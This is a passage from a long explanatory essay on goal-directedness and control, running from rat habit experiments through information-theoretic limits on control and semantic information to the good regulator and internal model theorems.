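The rats then returned to the lever, which no longer produced food. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the controls. Illness alone cannot explain the difference, because both groups had been ill, and later tests confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong.

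Withholding the food was essential because it meant that no rat had ever pressed the lever and received food it disliked. If training had only strengthened a tendency to press at the sight of the lever, the new aversion should have made no difference until the rats tasted the food again. To press less straight away, a rat had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing produced this food and that the food was now unpleasant. In *Stimulus control of habits*, however, rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed as much as rats without one while the levers produced nothing, and pressed less only when the pellets came back. Testing them only with pellets would have made this habit look like goal-directed behaviour.

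Rats can also lose their sensitivity to the food's value. *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) summarises a 1982 study in which Christopher Adams let some rats make 100 rewarded presses and others 500. After he devalued the food, the rats with 100 presses pressed less, but those with 500 pressed as much as rats whose food he had not devalued. Dickinson argued in 1985 that the real cause was the steady rate at which well-trained rats press, rather than the amount of training. Because its rate is steady, a well-trained rat no longer experiences changes in reward that go with changes in its pressing. Someone trying to understand a heating system has a similar problem if the relevant variables hardly vary together in the records.

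Some later results fit this explanation. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats trained to press for alcohol over at least 100 sessions still pressed less after drinking their fill. They needed about three presses for each reward, so pressing faster always brought more. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi (2017) made a reward available only about once a minute, so extra presses gained little. Groups of 10 or 11 rats trained for 2, 8 or 16 days. As Dickinson would expect, the rats trained for 8 days responded to the devaluation and those trained for 16 days ignored it. But the rats trained for only 2 days also ignored it, which his explanation does not predict.

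The evidence in people is less consistent. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the overtraining effect as repeatedly replicated in both animals and humans, but *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures to produce habits experimentally in people. One possible reason is that some of these experiments devalued the outcome by instruction, which may encourage participants to think about their goals.

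A rat that presses less has lost a goal but has not necessarily gained a new one. Offering a choice between two actions comes closer to testing goal substitution. Klossek and colleagues had 42 children aged three and four touch pictures of butterflies to play clips from two cartoons, then repeatedly showed them the clips from one cartoon. Children who had practised with both pictures on the screen preferred the picture that had played the other cartoon. Children who had practised with one picture at a time did not show this preference, although they had seen about the same number of clips. Having a choice during training seems to keep behaviour sensitive to its outcome.

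The same animal can also be goal-directed in one activity and habitual in another. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training*, heavily trained mice kept pressing a lever for a devalued reward, but their licking and their checks for the reward remained sensitive to its value. Even the pressing may have a more limited goal. If an experimenter moved the lever a little to one side, a heavily trained rat would presumably reach for it there, so the rat may be pressing to control the lever's position rather than to get food. Food still explains how the rat acquired the habit, which would not have formed if pressing had never produced food.

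### The screw objection

All these tests check for dependence, which is easy to find because turning almost any screw on a machine changes what it does. Flint suggested "redirectability" as an additional property for distinguishing an agent from its environment. Kenton and colleagues raise a similar problem with this, which is that intervening on almost any variable will change the outcome.

The goal-substitution test is more demanding because the new setting must bring about the particular outcome it represents, despite disturbances. Suppose the 1,000-watt electric heater, which kept a room ten degrees warmer than the air outdoors, has a screw for adjusting its power. When it is 10 °C outdoors, turning the screw up to 1,200 watts raises the room from 20 to 22 °C. If someone marked that position "22 °C", the screw would pass a simple version of the test that day. But when the outdoor temperature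 falls to 0 °C, the room settles at 12 °C and the screw fails the test.

The marble in the bowl is harder to exclude. If someone slides the bowl ten centimetres to the left, the marble comes to rest ten centimetres further left, wherever it starts and even after a push. The position of the bowl therefore seems to work like a goal setting. But the marble has no separate sensed state, *s*, which an experimenter could change without changing the world condition that it registers. Kennaway gives the example of a candle beside a thermostat. If the candle warms the sensor by three degrees, an integral controller will let the room fall to 17 °C with the dial at 20. The marble can't be affected by a sensing error like this, because the force on it depends directly on where it is.

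The experimenter needs to know which variable she has changed, because turning the dial down by three degrees would cool the room as much as the candle does. The dial and the sensor are easy to tell apart in a thermostat, but their equivalents in a brain are much harder to distinguish. Researchers who edit the body plans of growing animals or the internal states of neural networks face the same difficulty.

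### What calling a system goal-directed explains

Suppose an experimenter has shown that the boiler's behaviour depends on the dial. The dial's position, the bend of the strip and the current in the wire now seem to explain why the boiler lights each time, and it is unclear what calling the system goal-directed adds.

The problem is worse if representation depends on history. The accidental thermostat from the scrapyard could respond exactly like a factory-made one in every possible situation. If only the factory-made one's dial represents a temperature, then only the factory-made one is goal-directed in Adams's sense. Goal-directedness would then not *supervene* on a system's dispositions, meaning that two systems could have all the same dispositions and still differ in whether they are goal-directed. It is therefore hard to see how goal-directedness could help to explain what either thermostat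 does.

Enç and Adams (1992), in *Functions and Goal Directedness*, raise this question for functions as well as goals. They answer that neither property produces its effects through a special causal mechanism. Each matters to explanation because of how it classifies the events to be explained. For example, the current in a wire explains why a gas valve opened at two minutes past six. Describing the same event as an attempt to warm a room groups it with a feverish person reaching for a blanket and an iguana moving towards a lamp. These events share no physical mechanism, and the group can also include failed attempts.

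On this view, the goal-substitution test shows that the dial's physical position affects the boiler, but not that the position's *meaning* 20 °C has any further effect. A critic could conclude that the classification adds nothing, since it doesn't help predict how a thermostat with known dispositions will behave. But it may help explain events outside the thermostat. If rooms settle at 17 °C when the dial of a factory-made thermostat is at 20, the manufacturer has a reason to change the design. The scrapyard thermostat might produce the same temperatures, but it has no designer whose plan it has failed to fulfil.

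## How much information control requires

The thermostat with the jammed metal strip could not control the room's temperature because it had no information about it. Information theory makes it possible to calculate how much information a controller needs. Its basic measure is *entropy*, the average uncertainty about a variable.

Take a round tray with a mark on its rim that can point north, east, south or west. If all four positions are equally likely, it takes two yes-or-no questions to find out where the mark is, so its entropy is two bits. In general, if a variable *X* takes each value *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy is

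*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

If the mark pointed north half the time, east a quarter of the time, and south and west an eighth of the time each, the entropy would be only 1.75 bits, because an observer could often guess right.

Now suppose that a sensor distinguishes only two cases: the mark points north or east, or it points south or west. With four equally likely positions, two remain possible after each reading, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. The *mutual information* between the position *X* and the reading *C* is the average reduction in uncertainty:

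*I*(*X*;*C*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*C*) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit

Here *H*(*X*|*C*) is the average entropy of *X* that remains once the reading *C* is known. If the sensor gave the wrong answer one time in ten, the mutual information would be only 0.53 bits.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In the 1950s the cyberneticist Ross Ashby derived a limit on control by counting possibilities. Suppose a cold front can lower a room's temperature by any whole number of degrees from 0 to 7, and the heater has four settings, which add 0, 2, 4 or 6 degrees. A controller that picks the highest setting no greater than the loss leaves the room either at its target or one degree below. With eight disturbances and four responses, no controller can reduce the number of possible outcomes below two.

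The law applies when a fixed response gives different outcomes for different disturbances. The heater meets this condition, since any one setting leaves the room at eight different temperatures after the eight losses. Each response can therefore bring at most one disturbance to a given outcome, and four responses can bring at most four disturbances to it. Eight disturbances must then lead to at least two outcomes. If *D*, *R* and *O* are the numbers of disturbances, responses and outcomes,

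*O* ≥ *D*/*R*, or log₂ *O* ≥ log₂ *D* − log₂ *R*

For the heater, the logarithms give 3 − 2 = 1 bit of remaining variety. This calculation requires that different disturbances produce different outcomes when the response is the same. Otherwise, a single response can turn many disturbances into one outcome, as when a closed shutter keeps out both a breeze and a gale.

Ashby's count does not measure how far the outcomes are from the goal. If the heater's settings added 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees, a controller could still limit the outcomes to two by keeping the room on target after losses of 0 to 3 degrees and leaving it exactly four degrees too cold after larger ones. A better controller by ordinary standards would use full power against the larger losses. This would produce five outcomes, but the room would be warmer on average.

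The calculation also assumes that the controller can tell the disturbances apart. If the sensor distinguished only small losses from large ones, a controller with a fixed rule would use at most two of its four settings, and at least four outcomes would remain.

### What a bit of feedback is worth

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a more general limit on what a sensor can contribute. They compared closed-loop control, which uses information about the system's state, with *open-loop* control, which does not. A boiler on a timer is under open-loop control. If Δ*H* is the amount by which a controller reduces the system's entropy in one action, then

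Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*(*X*;*C*)

where Δ*H*(open) is the largest reduction that any open-loop action can achieve. Each bit that the controller gathers can remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

Suppose the controller can only rotate the tray by quarter turns. The same rotation never moves two different starting positions to the same place, so without a sensor the four positions remain equally likely, and the best open-loop reduction in entropy is zero. With the one-bit sensor, the controller can give the tray a half turn when the mark points south or west and otherwise leave it alone. The mark then always ends up pointing north or east, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. Entropy has fallen from two bits to one, the largest reduction the bound allows with this sensor.

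An irreversible action can remove more uncertainty without any sensor. If the tray has a peg that catches on a stop at north, pushing the tray round until it stops removes both bits. Friction similarly removes uncertainty about the position of a marble in a bowl, because the marble comes to rest at the bottom wherever it starts inside the rim.

The proof treats a closed-loop controller as a collection of open-loop controllers, each acting on the states consistent with one reading. None of their actions can remove more than Δ*H*(open), so someone who knows the reading is left with at least *H*(*X*|*C*) − Δ*H*(open) bits of uncertainty on average. Someone who does not know the reading is at least as uncertain. The total reduction is therefore at most *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*C*) + Δ*H*(open), where *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*C*) is the mutual information between *X* and *C*.

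This argument requires Δ*H*(open) to be the maximum over all starting distributions, as *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2004) makes explicit. Suppose that a ball is equally likely to be in any of four boxes. One action moves it from box 1 or 2 to box 1, from box 3 to box 2, and from box 4 to box 3. A second action moves it from box 3 or 4 to box 1, from box 1 to box 2, and from box 2 to box 3. Without a sensor, either action removes only half a bit of entropy. With a one-bit sensor that shows whether the ball is in the first two boxes or the last two, the controller can bring it to box 1 every time, which removes two bits. This would break the bound if Δ*H*(open) were half a bit. But the first action removes a whole bit when the ball's probabilities of starting in box 1 and box 2 are one half each, so the correct value is one bit.

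A controller can also waste information. Suppose that a room's deviations from its target and a thermometer's errors both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 °C. A reading then carries half a bit about the deviation. If the controller corrects by the full reading, it replaces the original deviation with the thermometer's error, so the standard deviation stays at 2 °C. If it corrects by half the reading, the standard deviation falls to 1.4 °C and the entropy falls by the full half bit. Touchette and Lloyd show that the best fraction of the reading to correct by is *P*/(*P* + *N*), where *P* is the variance of the deviations and *N* the variance of the errors.

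Touchette and Lloyd's bound limits how narrow the range of final states can be, but it does not specify where that range should lie. A sensor on the tray that always gave the wrong reading would carry one bit, as much as a perfect one. A controller that acted on its readings would leave the mark pointing south or west every time, and would still remove one bit of entropy. Touchette and Lloyd accept that control requires more than limiting entropy, and call the ability to limit it a prerequisite. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to convex cost functions. The squared distance from a target is one such function, but the user has to supply the target.

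### The data-rate theorem

Some systems need a steady flow of information just to avoid disaster. If someone balancing a broom upright on her palm keeps her hand still, a small lean roughly doubles every fifth of a second for a broomstick 1.2 metres long. Let *x*(*t*) be the lean at step *t*, *u*(*t*) the correction and *a* the factor by which an uncorrected lean grows. Then

*x*(*t* + 1) = *a x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*)

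The system is unstable if *a* is greater than 1 or less than −1. By the *data-rate theorem*, a controller then needs more than log₂|*a*| bits a step to stabilise it. For the broom, *a* is 2, so the controller needs more than one bit a step, or five bits a second.

Suppose the controller knows only that the broom's lean is between −1 and +1 degree. Without a correction, the lean will be between −2 and +2 degrees at the next step. One bit is enough to show which way the broom is leaning, which narrows the range to two degrees on one side, and a correction of one degree brings it back to between −1 and +1. One bit a step therefore keeps the uncertainty from growing but cannot reduce it. Three possible messages a step carry up to 1.58 bits and let the controller divide the four-degree range into thirds, which reduces its uncertainty by a third each step. The controller could also use one bit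 at most steps and two bits occasionally, since only the average has to exceed one bit a step.

*Control Capacity* (2017) gives another way to picture the theorem. Doubling the lean moves every digit of its binary form one place to the left, as multiplying by ten does in decimal. The controller has to cancel one leading digit at each step, so it needs that digit's value. Digits that were too small to matter keep moving left and eventually become large errors.

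Random disturbances make the task harder. In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) considered a controller that receives one of a fixed number of messages at each step. They proved that, when *a* is at least 1, the smallest number of possible messages that can stabilize the system is the whole part of *a* plus one. The broom therefore needs three possible messages, and a system with *a* = 1.5 needs two, which is one bit per step.

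In an example where *a* is 1.5, disturbances add at most one degree at each step. If the lean is within *C* degrees of upright, a controller given *C* and the direction of the lean can keep the next lean within 0.75*C* + 1 degrees. Repeating this brings the limit down to four degrees. A rare, much larger disturbance could push the lean outside the controller's assumed range, so Kostina and colleagues' controller occasionally uses a bit to check whether the lean is still within range. If it is not, the controller widens the range until it includes the lean.

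Controlling a system with several independent unstable directions requires an information rate equal to the sum of the rates for each direction. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003) credit this result to Nair and Evans in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*. If the broom can fall both forwards and sideways, the controller needs more than two bits a step.

Under the theorem, stabilizing an ordinary heated room requires no information, because deviations shrink without any correction, as they did with the 1,000-watt heater. Holding the room at 20 °C in changing weather does require information, because different disturbances call for different responses, as Ashby's law explains. Even with enough information, a control loop can be unstable, as the heating loop with *k* = 2.2 was.

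### Information about the goal

All these limits concern information about the world. Information about the goal is a separate quantity. Suppose that someone picks north, east, south or west at random, and a controller with a perfect sensor turns the tray until the mark points there. An observer who sees only the final position can work out which goal she picked. If *G* is the goal and *X*′ the final position,

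*I*(*G*;*X*′) = *H*(*G*) − *H*(*G*|*X*′) = 2 − 0 = 2 bits

The controller used two bits of information about the mark's starting position to ensure that the mark's final position carries no information about where it started.

With the one-bit sensor, the controller could at best bring the mark to the goal or to one other position, say the next one clockwise, with equal probability. The outcome would then carry one bit of information about the goal. A controller restricted to reversible actions therefore needs information about the world to make the outcome reflect the goal.

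But a high value of *I*(*G*;*X*′) does not show that the controller is pursuing *G*. A controller that always turned the tray a quarter turn too far would always miss the goal, yet the outcome would still identify the goal perfectly. The room's temperature would also match the tenant's dial, even though the dial is disconnected. A thermostat whose dial never moves has a goal with zero entropy, so the room's temperature carries no information about the goal, however well the thermostat works. Measuring this information requires varying the goal, as the goal-substitution test does.

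Some definitions of control include a goal. *Top-Down Causation by Information Control* (Auletta, Ellis and Jaeger, 2007) defines information control as the ability to use signals to attain or maintain a specific goal. It treats different operations as equivalent if they produce the same outcome relative to that goal, as a quarter-turn clockwise and three quarter-turns anticlockwise would. The definition is useful for describing how cells regulate themselves, but a researcher has to know the goal before applying it.

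### Direction round a loop

Mutual information is symmetric, so *I*(*X*;*Y*) equals *I*(*Y*;*X*). A room's temperature and its heating therefore carry the same amount of information about each other. Its value does not show how much of the relation comes from the room's effect on the thermostat and how much from the boiler's effect on the room.

*Transfer entropy* uses the order of events to separate them. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define the transfer entropy from *Y* to *X* at time *t* as

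*T*(*Y* → *X*) = *I*(*Y*(*t*);*X*(*t* + 1)|*X*(*t*))

Transfer entropy from *Y* to *X* is the information that the present state of *Y* gives about the next state of *X*, beyond what the present state of *X* already gives. It can differ from the transfer entropy from *X* to *Y*.

*Directed information* takes in the whole history. From a system's states *X* to a controller's actions *C*, it is the sum over all steps of

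*I*(*X*(1), …, *X*(*t*);*C*(*t*)|*C*(1), …, *C*(*t* − 1))

When a controller acts repeatedly, each term measures what the latest action reveals about the system that earlier actions did not. *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) shows that only new information reduces entropy, and calculates the total reduction by conditioning each step on past control actions. For example, after the one-bit controller has brought the tray's mark to north or east, a second reading of the same sensor gives no new information.

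Neither measure is a reliable test of causation. If the weather affects a thermometer by the window an hour before it affects one in an inner wall, the first thermometer will help predict the second, and both measures will show a flow of information between two instruments that have no effect on each other. The measures can also miss a real effect. If either of two switches can turn a staircase light on or off, and people set both at random, the position of one switch alone doesn't help predict whether the light is on, even though flipping that switch always changes the light.

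Transfer entropy can miss the causal links in a feedback loop too. Take the heating loop with *k* = 0.5, the dial at 20 °C and an unheated temperature that stays at 5 °C. Whenever the room is at 12.5 °C, it will be at 16.25 °C one step later, so knowing the heating adds nothing to the prediction. Similarly, whenever the heating is adding 7.5 degrees, it will add 11.25 at the next step, so knowing the room's temperature adds nothing. The transfer entropy is zero in both directions, although the heating warms the room and the room's temperature controls the heating. Changing weather would make some of this dependence visible. An intervention would reveal the dependence, as it would with Kennaway's vanishing correlations.

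A fixed goal carries no information by either measure. A dial that never moves cannot reduce uncertainty, so it sends no information to the comparator, even though the boiler's behaviour depends on its setting.

### Information that matters for survival

A system's state can carry much information that makes no difference to the system. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define *semantic information* as the information about the environment that is causally necessary for a system to maintain its own existence. They contrast it with *syntactic information*, which is correlation of any kind.

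Rocks and birds illustrate the idea. If someone swaps rocks between fields, the rocks last just as long, so their correlations with their surroundings contribute nothing to their survival. Birds that have hidden food for the winter remember where it is. If someone moves the birds to random places in the forest, their memories no longer match the hiding places, and more birds die.

The procedure for measuring semantic information makes this kind of swap precise:

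1. A researcher divides the world into a system and its environment. She specifies how their states are distributed at the start and chooses a period over which to follow them.
2. She chooses a *viability function*, which measures how well the system maintains its existence. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative of the entropy of the system's own states, because an organism can stay alive in only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of its parts.
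3. She calculates the system's viability at the end of the period with all its correlations intact.
4. She sorts the environment's states into groups and scrambles the system's correlations within each group. The system's state then depends on which group the environment is in, but not on which member of the group. She runs the process again and recalculates viability.
5. She tries every possible grouping and finds the one that preserves the least mutual information without changing viability. The mutual information that it preserves is the semantic information.

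Kolchinsky and Wolpert apply this to a simulated agent in a row of five locations. The agent starts in the middle and knows exactly where the food is, which gives it log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits of information. It moves towards the food, eats when the food is at most one location away, and dies if it goes too long without eating. When the food is in any of the three central locations, the agent can eat immediately, so it does not need to know which of the three holds the food. Scrambling that distinction leaves three cases with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and an entropy of 1.37 bits. About 59 per cent of the agent's information is therefore semantic.

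A different agent could survive in that world with less information than this. If it headed for the second location unless the food was in the fifth, it would always eat, and it would need only to distinguish the fifth location from the rest, which takes 0.72 bits. The original agent needs more because scrambling the other four locations together would sometimes send it to the fourth when the food was in the first. Semantic information therefore measures how much information a system needs given the way it uses that information.

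The amount of information also differs from its value. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a hamburger containing a million joules of energy. It is equally likely to be in either of two places, and the system has time to visit only one. With one bit of information about the hamburger's location, the system gains an extra half a million joules on average. Acquiring a bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Information can also have negative value. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would do better if its information were scrambled.

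For information that a system acquires over time, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble transfer entropy instead of the initial correlations. *Semantic Information in MC* (2024) applies this version to a simulated bacterium that follows chemical signals to nutrients. The bacterium needed three receptors to extract the relevant information at one rate of nutrient production, and four at two others. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) simulated an agent searching for resources in two dimensions and added noise to its sensor. *The Physics of Life* (2025) describes the result as a plateau: a little noise destroyed correlations without affecting survival, which declined only when the noise passed a threshold.

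### Objections to semantic information

"Semantic" normally refers to meaning, and surviving because of a correlation is not obviously the same as understanding or representing anything. *Not All Structure and Dynamics Are Equal*, which defends the approach, concedes that its use of the word is non-standard, but argues that theories based on propositions or knowledge have made little progress in explaining how meaning arises from physical interactions. Even if that is true, the new measure may be explaining something other than meaning.

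The result also depends on the researcher's choices. *Which Structures Carry Information?* (2024) points out that she has to specify an organism and a criterion of viability before applying the measure. She also has to decide where the system ends and its environment begins. The period matters too, as *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) notes. An animal that can go three days without food has no semantic information about food over one day.

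According to *The Physics of Life*, the viability function does not come from outside the system, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the scientist chooses it. They argue that this choice is less arbitrary than assigning the system a goal, because a system must exist to achieve almost anything else. They also acknowledge that low entropy is an imperfect criterion, because a system that isn't viable, such as a mouse frozen solid, can have low entropy too.

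Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave out evolutionary history so that their measure can apply to newly made systems as well as evolved ones. Their measure assigns the same semantic information to any two systems with the same dynamics and surroundings, whatever their origins. This avoids the problem of the scrapyard thermostat, but it also gives up the standard that history provided for saying which part of a system is at fault. *The Natural Philosophy of Economic Information* tries to restore that history by combining their measure with an evolutionary theory of signs.

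A more serious problem with using the measure to find goals is that many goals have nothing to do with survival. A thermostat lasts about as long whether or not its strip registers the room's temperature, so it has almost no semantic information. A moth circling a lamp is pursuing something that may kill it. Researchers can replace survival with another standard, such as completing a predefined task. *A Role for Bottom-Up Synthetic Cells in the Internet of Bio-Nano Things?* does this for nonliving artificial cells, and discusses how much information they need for tasks such as releasing a toxin that kills cancer cells. A thermostat would have plenty of semantic information if its task were to hold the room at 20 °C, but the researchers would then have supplied the goal themselves.

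Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a physical system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information, and *What does it mean to be an agent?* proposes ranking systems on this basis. However, a system's survival can depend on a correlation it does not use. Suppose pale moths live on pale trees and dark moths on dark trees, and birds eat the moths they can see. Moving the moths to random trees would kill many of them, so their colouring carries up to one bit of semantic information about the bark. Yet a moth's colour is not a goal representation, and no comparator uses it to correct an error.

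A controller may need enough different responses, enough bits of information about the current state, and new information at a fast enough rate. A shortage of any of these can rule out a proposed explanation of how a system reaches its goal. Having all three doesn't show which outcome, if any, the system is organised to bring about.

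## Whether a good controller must contain a model

A controller needs information about the disturbances it faces. Several theorems appear to show that it also needs a *model*, something inside it that mirrors how the world changes. Adams's conditions for goal-directedness require a representation of the goal and information about the current state, but no model to predict how one state leads to the next.

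Whether this is an omission depends partly on what counts as a model. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), even the narrower term "world model" is ambiguous, because AI researchers apply it to things as different as learned simulators and video generators.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known theorem comes from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), by the engineer Roger Conant and Ashby. They considered a regulator that responds to the state of another system. Each state occurs with a fixed probability, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. They called regulation successful when the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible.

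Suppose a room has a boiler and a fan heater that each add four degrees. Half of all days are mild and the other half are cold. The table gives the room's temperature in °C.

| Weather | Heating off | Boiler | Fan heater | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 | 24 | 24 | 28 |
| Cold | 16 | 20 | 20 | 24 |

A controller that leaves the heating off on mild days and runs the boiler on cold days keeps the room at 20 °C, so the outcomes have zero entropy. If it left the boiler off on a quarter of the cold days, the room would be at 16 °C one day in eight, and the entropy would be 0.54 bits.

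Conant and Ashby's proof generalises this comparison. Suppose a regulator sometimes reaches one outcome and sometimes another from the same state. Shifting some probability between the two outcomes, in one direction or the other, would make their probabilities more unequal, which always lowers the entropy. A regulator that minimises the entropy must therefore produce only one outcome from each state.

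An optimal regulator can respond to the same state in different ways. On cold days, the controller could toss a coin to choose between the boiler and the fan heater, and the room would be at 20 °C either way. Always choosing the same heater on those days would give the same outcomes and make the regulator's response a function of the state. According to Conant and Ashby's theorem, the simplest optimal regulator is of this kind. They call it a model because its responses are the system's states "seen through a mapping".

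This result is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. The coin-tossing controller is as good as any other, yet it is not a model in Conant and Ashby's sense. They acknowledge such cases and call these regulators "unnecessarily complex". Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, doubts that description, since a controller with some randomness may be easier to build than one without any.

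A function of the state can also have the same value in every state. In Thobani's example, the ground slopes so that a golf ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest regulator holds the putter at one fixed angle. That angle is still a function of the hole's location, so the putter counts as a model of the location, even though its angle would be the same wherever the hole was.

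The theorem's definition of success also leaves out the goal. A controller that ran the boiler on mild days and both heaters on cold days would keep the room at 24 °C. Its outcomes would have zero entropy, so it would count as optimal under the theorem even if the occupants wanted 20 °C.

Conant and Ashby concluded that a brain must build models of its environment to regulate successfully and efficiently, but a fixed list of reflexes, one for each situation, would satisfy their theorem just as well. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth wrote that their paper's title and summary might be the most misleading he had seen on a mathematical paper. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, still take the theorem to say that every good regulator must contain a good approximation of its system.

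Conant and Ashby were mainly interested in regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance before any error occurs. Their example is a cow in a stream of icy air. Nerves in its skin register the cold, and its brain temperature rises without falling first. They considered control by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", since the regulator can correct an error only after it occurs. However, some error-driven loops eventually remove the error completely, and a different theorem covers what they must contain.

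### The internal model principle

A controller that exactly cancels a whole class of disturbances must contain something that can generate disturbances of that class. The control theorists Francis and Wonham established this result, called the *internal model principle*, in the 1970s.

A constant disturbance is the simplest case. If a room would be at 5 °C without heating and the dial is set to 20 °C, the heating must keep adding 15 degrees even when the error is zero. The proportional heater cannot do this, because its output is a multiple of the error. An engineer could make it always add an extra 15 degrees, but this would fail if the unheated temperature fell to 3 °C. To cancel every constant disturbance, the controller needs a part that can stay at any level when there is no error, which integral control provides. When the error, *e*, is zero, its heating follows the rule *o*(*t* + 1)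 = *o*(*t*), just as a constant disturbance follows *d*(*t* + 1) = *d*(*t*). The controller therefore contains a generator of constant signals, which earlier errors have set to the right level.

The same controller left the room two degrees too cold when the unheated temperature fell by one degree at every step, because it cannot generate a steady rise without an error. A second stored quantity, *v*, solves this problem:

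*v*(*t* + 1) = *v*(*t*) + *j e*(*t*)

*o*(*t* + 1) = *o*(*t*) + *v*(*t*) + *k e*(*t*)

With *k* at 0.5 and *j* at 0.1, the error shrinks to zero and *v* settles at 1, so the heating rises by one degree a step, exactly as fast as the weather cools. To cancel a daily cycle completely, the controller would need a part that keeps oscillating with a 24-hour period.

Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, proves a general version that applies to non-linear systems too. It relies on four assumptions:

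1. Whatever state the whole system starts in, the state of the outside world eventually determines the states of the controller and the thing it controls.
2. The error eventually becomes zero and stays there.
3. While the error is zero, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
4. The controller's states over time distinguish the different states of the outside world.

Under the third assumption, the controller runs by itself once the error is gone. Its states must still match those of a changing world, so its dynamics must reproduce the world's. Wonham also argues that if regulation stays perfect when the system's parameters change slightly, the controller must use both error feedback and an internal model.

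Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, question how widely these assumptions hold. If the goal is a range of temperatures and draughts arrive at random, a controller may have to react while the room is still within that range, which violates the third assumption. They also find it hard to justify the standard version's assumption that each state of the environment determines the state of the rest of the system. Without that assumption, they can show only that the controller models the whole system, including itself.

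Thobani objects that a system can satisfy all four assumptions without containing a real model. He imagines a bicycle riding over bumps that gradually flatten out. This system satisfies the assumptions, and the length of its suspension spring mirrors the height of the ground. But the spring mirrors the ground only because the ground is pushing on it, so nobody could use the spring alone to predict the next bump.

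Requiring the controller to run independently of the world doesn't solve the problem. In another of Thobani's examples, high and low waves alternate on a beach. If the first wave is high, it throws a rock up the beach; if it is low, it drags the rock to the seabed. No later wave moves the rock. The rock's position records the first wave and its radioactive decay marks the time, so together they indicate whether each later wave is high or low. Thobani concludes that a genuine model must make predictions that an agent can use.

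The integral controller seems to meet this standard minimally. If its sensor jams while showing no error, the heating continues at 15 degrees, which is correct as long as the weather stays the same. Its model amounts to the prediction that the disturbance will not change, and includes nothing about the walls, the boiler or what makes the weather cold.

### A theorem for embodied agents

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) drops most of these assumptions and uses a different notion of model. It describes an agent and its environment as two coupled systems. At each step, the agent's internal state determines its action, the environment changes and produces a sensor value, and the agent changes its state in response. The agent need not be able to observe the whole environment.

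An observer chooses a *good set*, the combinations of agent and environment states that count as success. A *regulating set* is a non-empty group of combinations within the good set that the system never leaves once inside. The agent is a good regulator if a regulating set exists. The good set can concern the agent's own states, so the definition covers an animal regulating its body temperature as well as a thermostat regulating a room.

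Suppose a room warms by one degree at each step while the boiler is on and cools by one degree while it is off. The thermostat turns the boiler on when it senses 19 °C or less and off when it senses 21 °C or more. At 20 °C it leaves the boiler as it was. If success means staying between 19 and 21 °C, one regulating set contains four combinations of boiler state and temperature: on at 19 or 20 °C, and off at 20 or 21 °C.

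An observer can use this set to attribute beliefs to the thermostat. When the boiler is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 °C, because the set pairs these temperatures with that state. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would:

| Belief before the step | Temperature sensed | Thermostat's new state | Belief after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 or 20 (boiler on) | 20 | On | 19 or 20 |
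| 19 or 20 (boiler on) | 21 | Off | 20 or 21 |
| 20 or 21 (boiler off) | 20 | Off | 20 or 21 |
| 20 or 21 (boiler off) | 19 | On | 19 or 20 |

Someone who knew how the boiler worked and saw a reading of 20 °C would know the temperature exactly, while the thermostat's new belief allows two temperatures. Virgo and colleagues permit this loss of information because they require only that each new belief include every possibility consistent with the evidence.

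They prove that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as having consistent beliefs about its environment according to which its goal is always satisfied. The proof is short because the attributed beliefs are another way of describing the regulating set. The system never leaves this set if and only if the beliefs update consistently.

The theorem also applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the observer attributes to it one unchanging belief, that the environment is somewhere in the regulating set. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose internal state changes with each clue. The 1,000-watt heater is like the doorstop, while the thermostat has a slightly richer model because its two states correspond to different temperatures.

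Even in the richer case, the observer supplies much of the model. The table relies on the boiler changing the temperature by one degree per step, but nothing in the thermostat specifies that rate. Virgo and colleagues accept that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent, which raises the wider question of whether agency depends on interpretation.

Their definition of regulation also requires only that the system stay within the good set from at least one starting state. A pencil balanced on its point would qualify if the observer's description left out draughts. To test for persistence, the observer has to include the disturbances in the environment.

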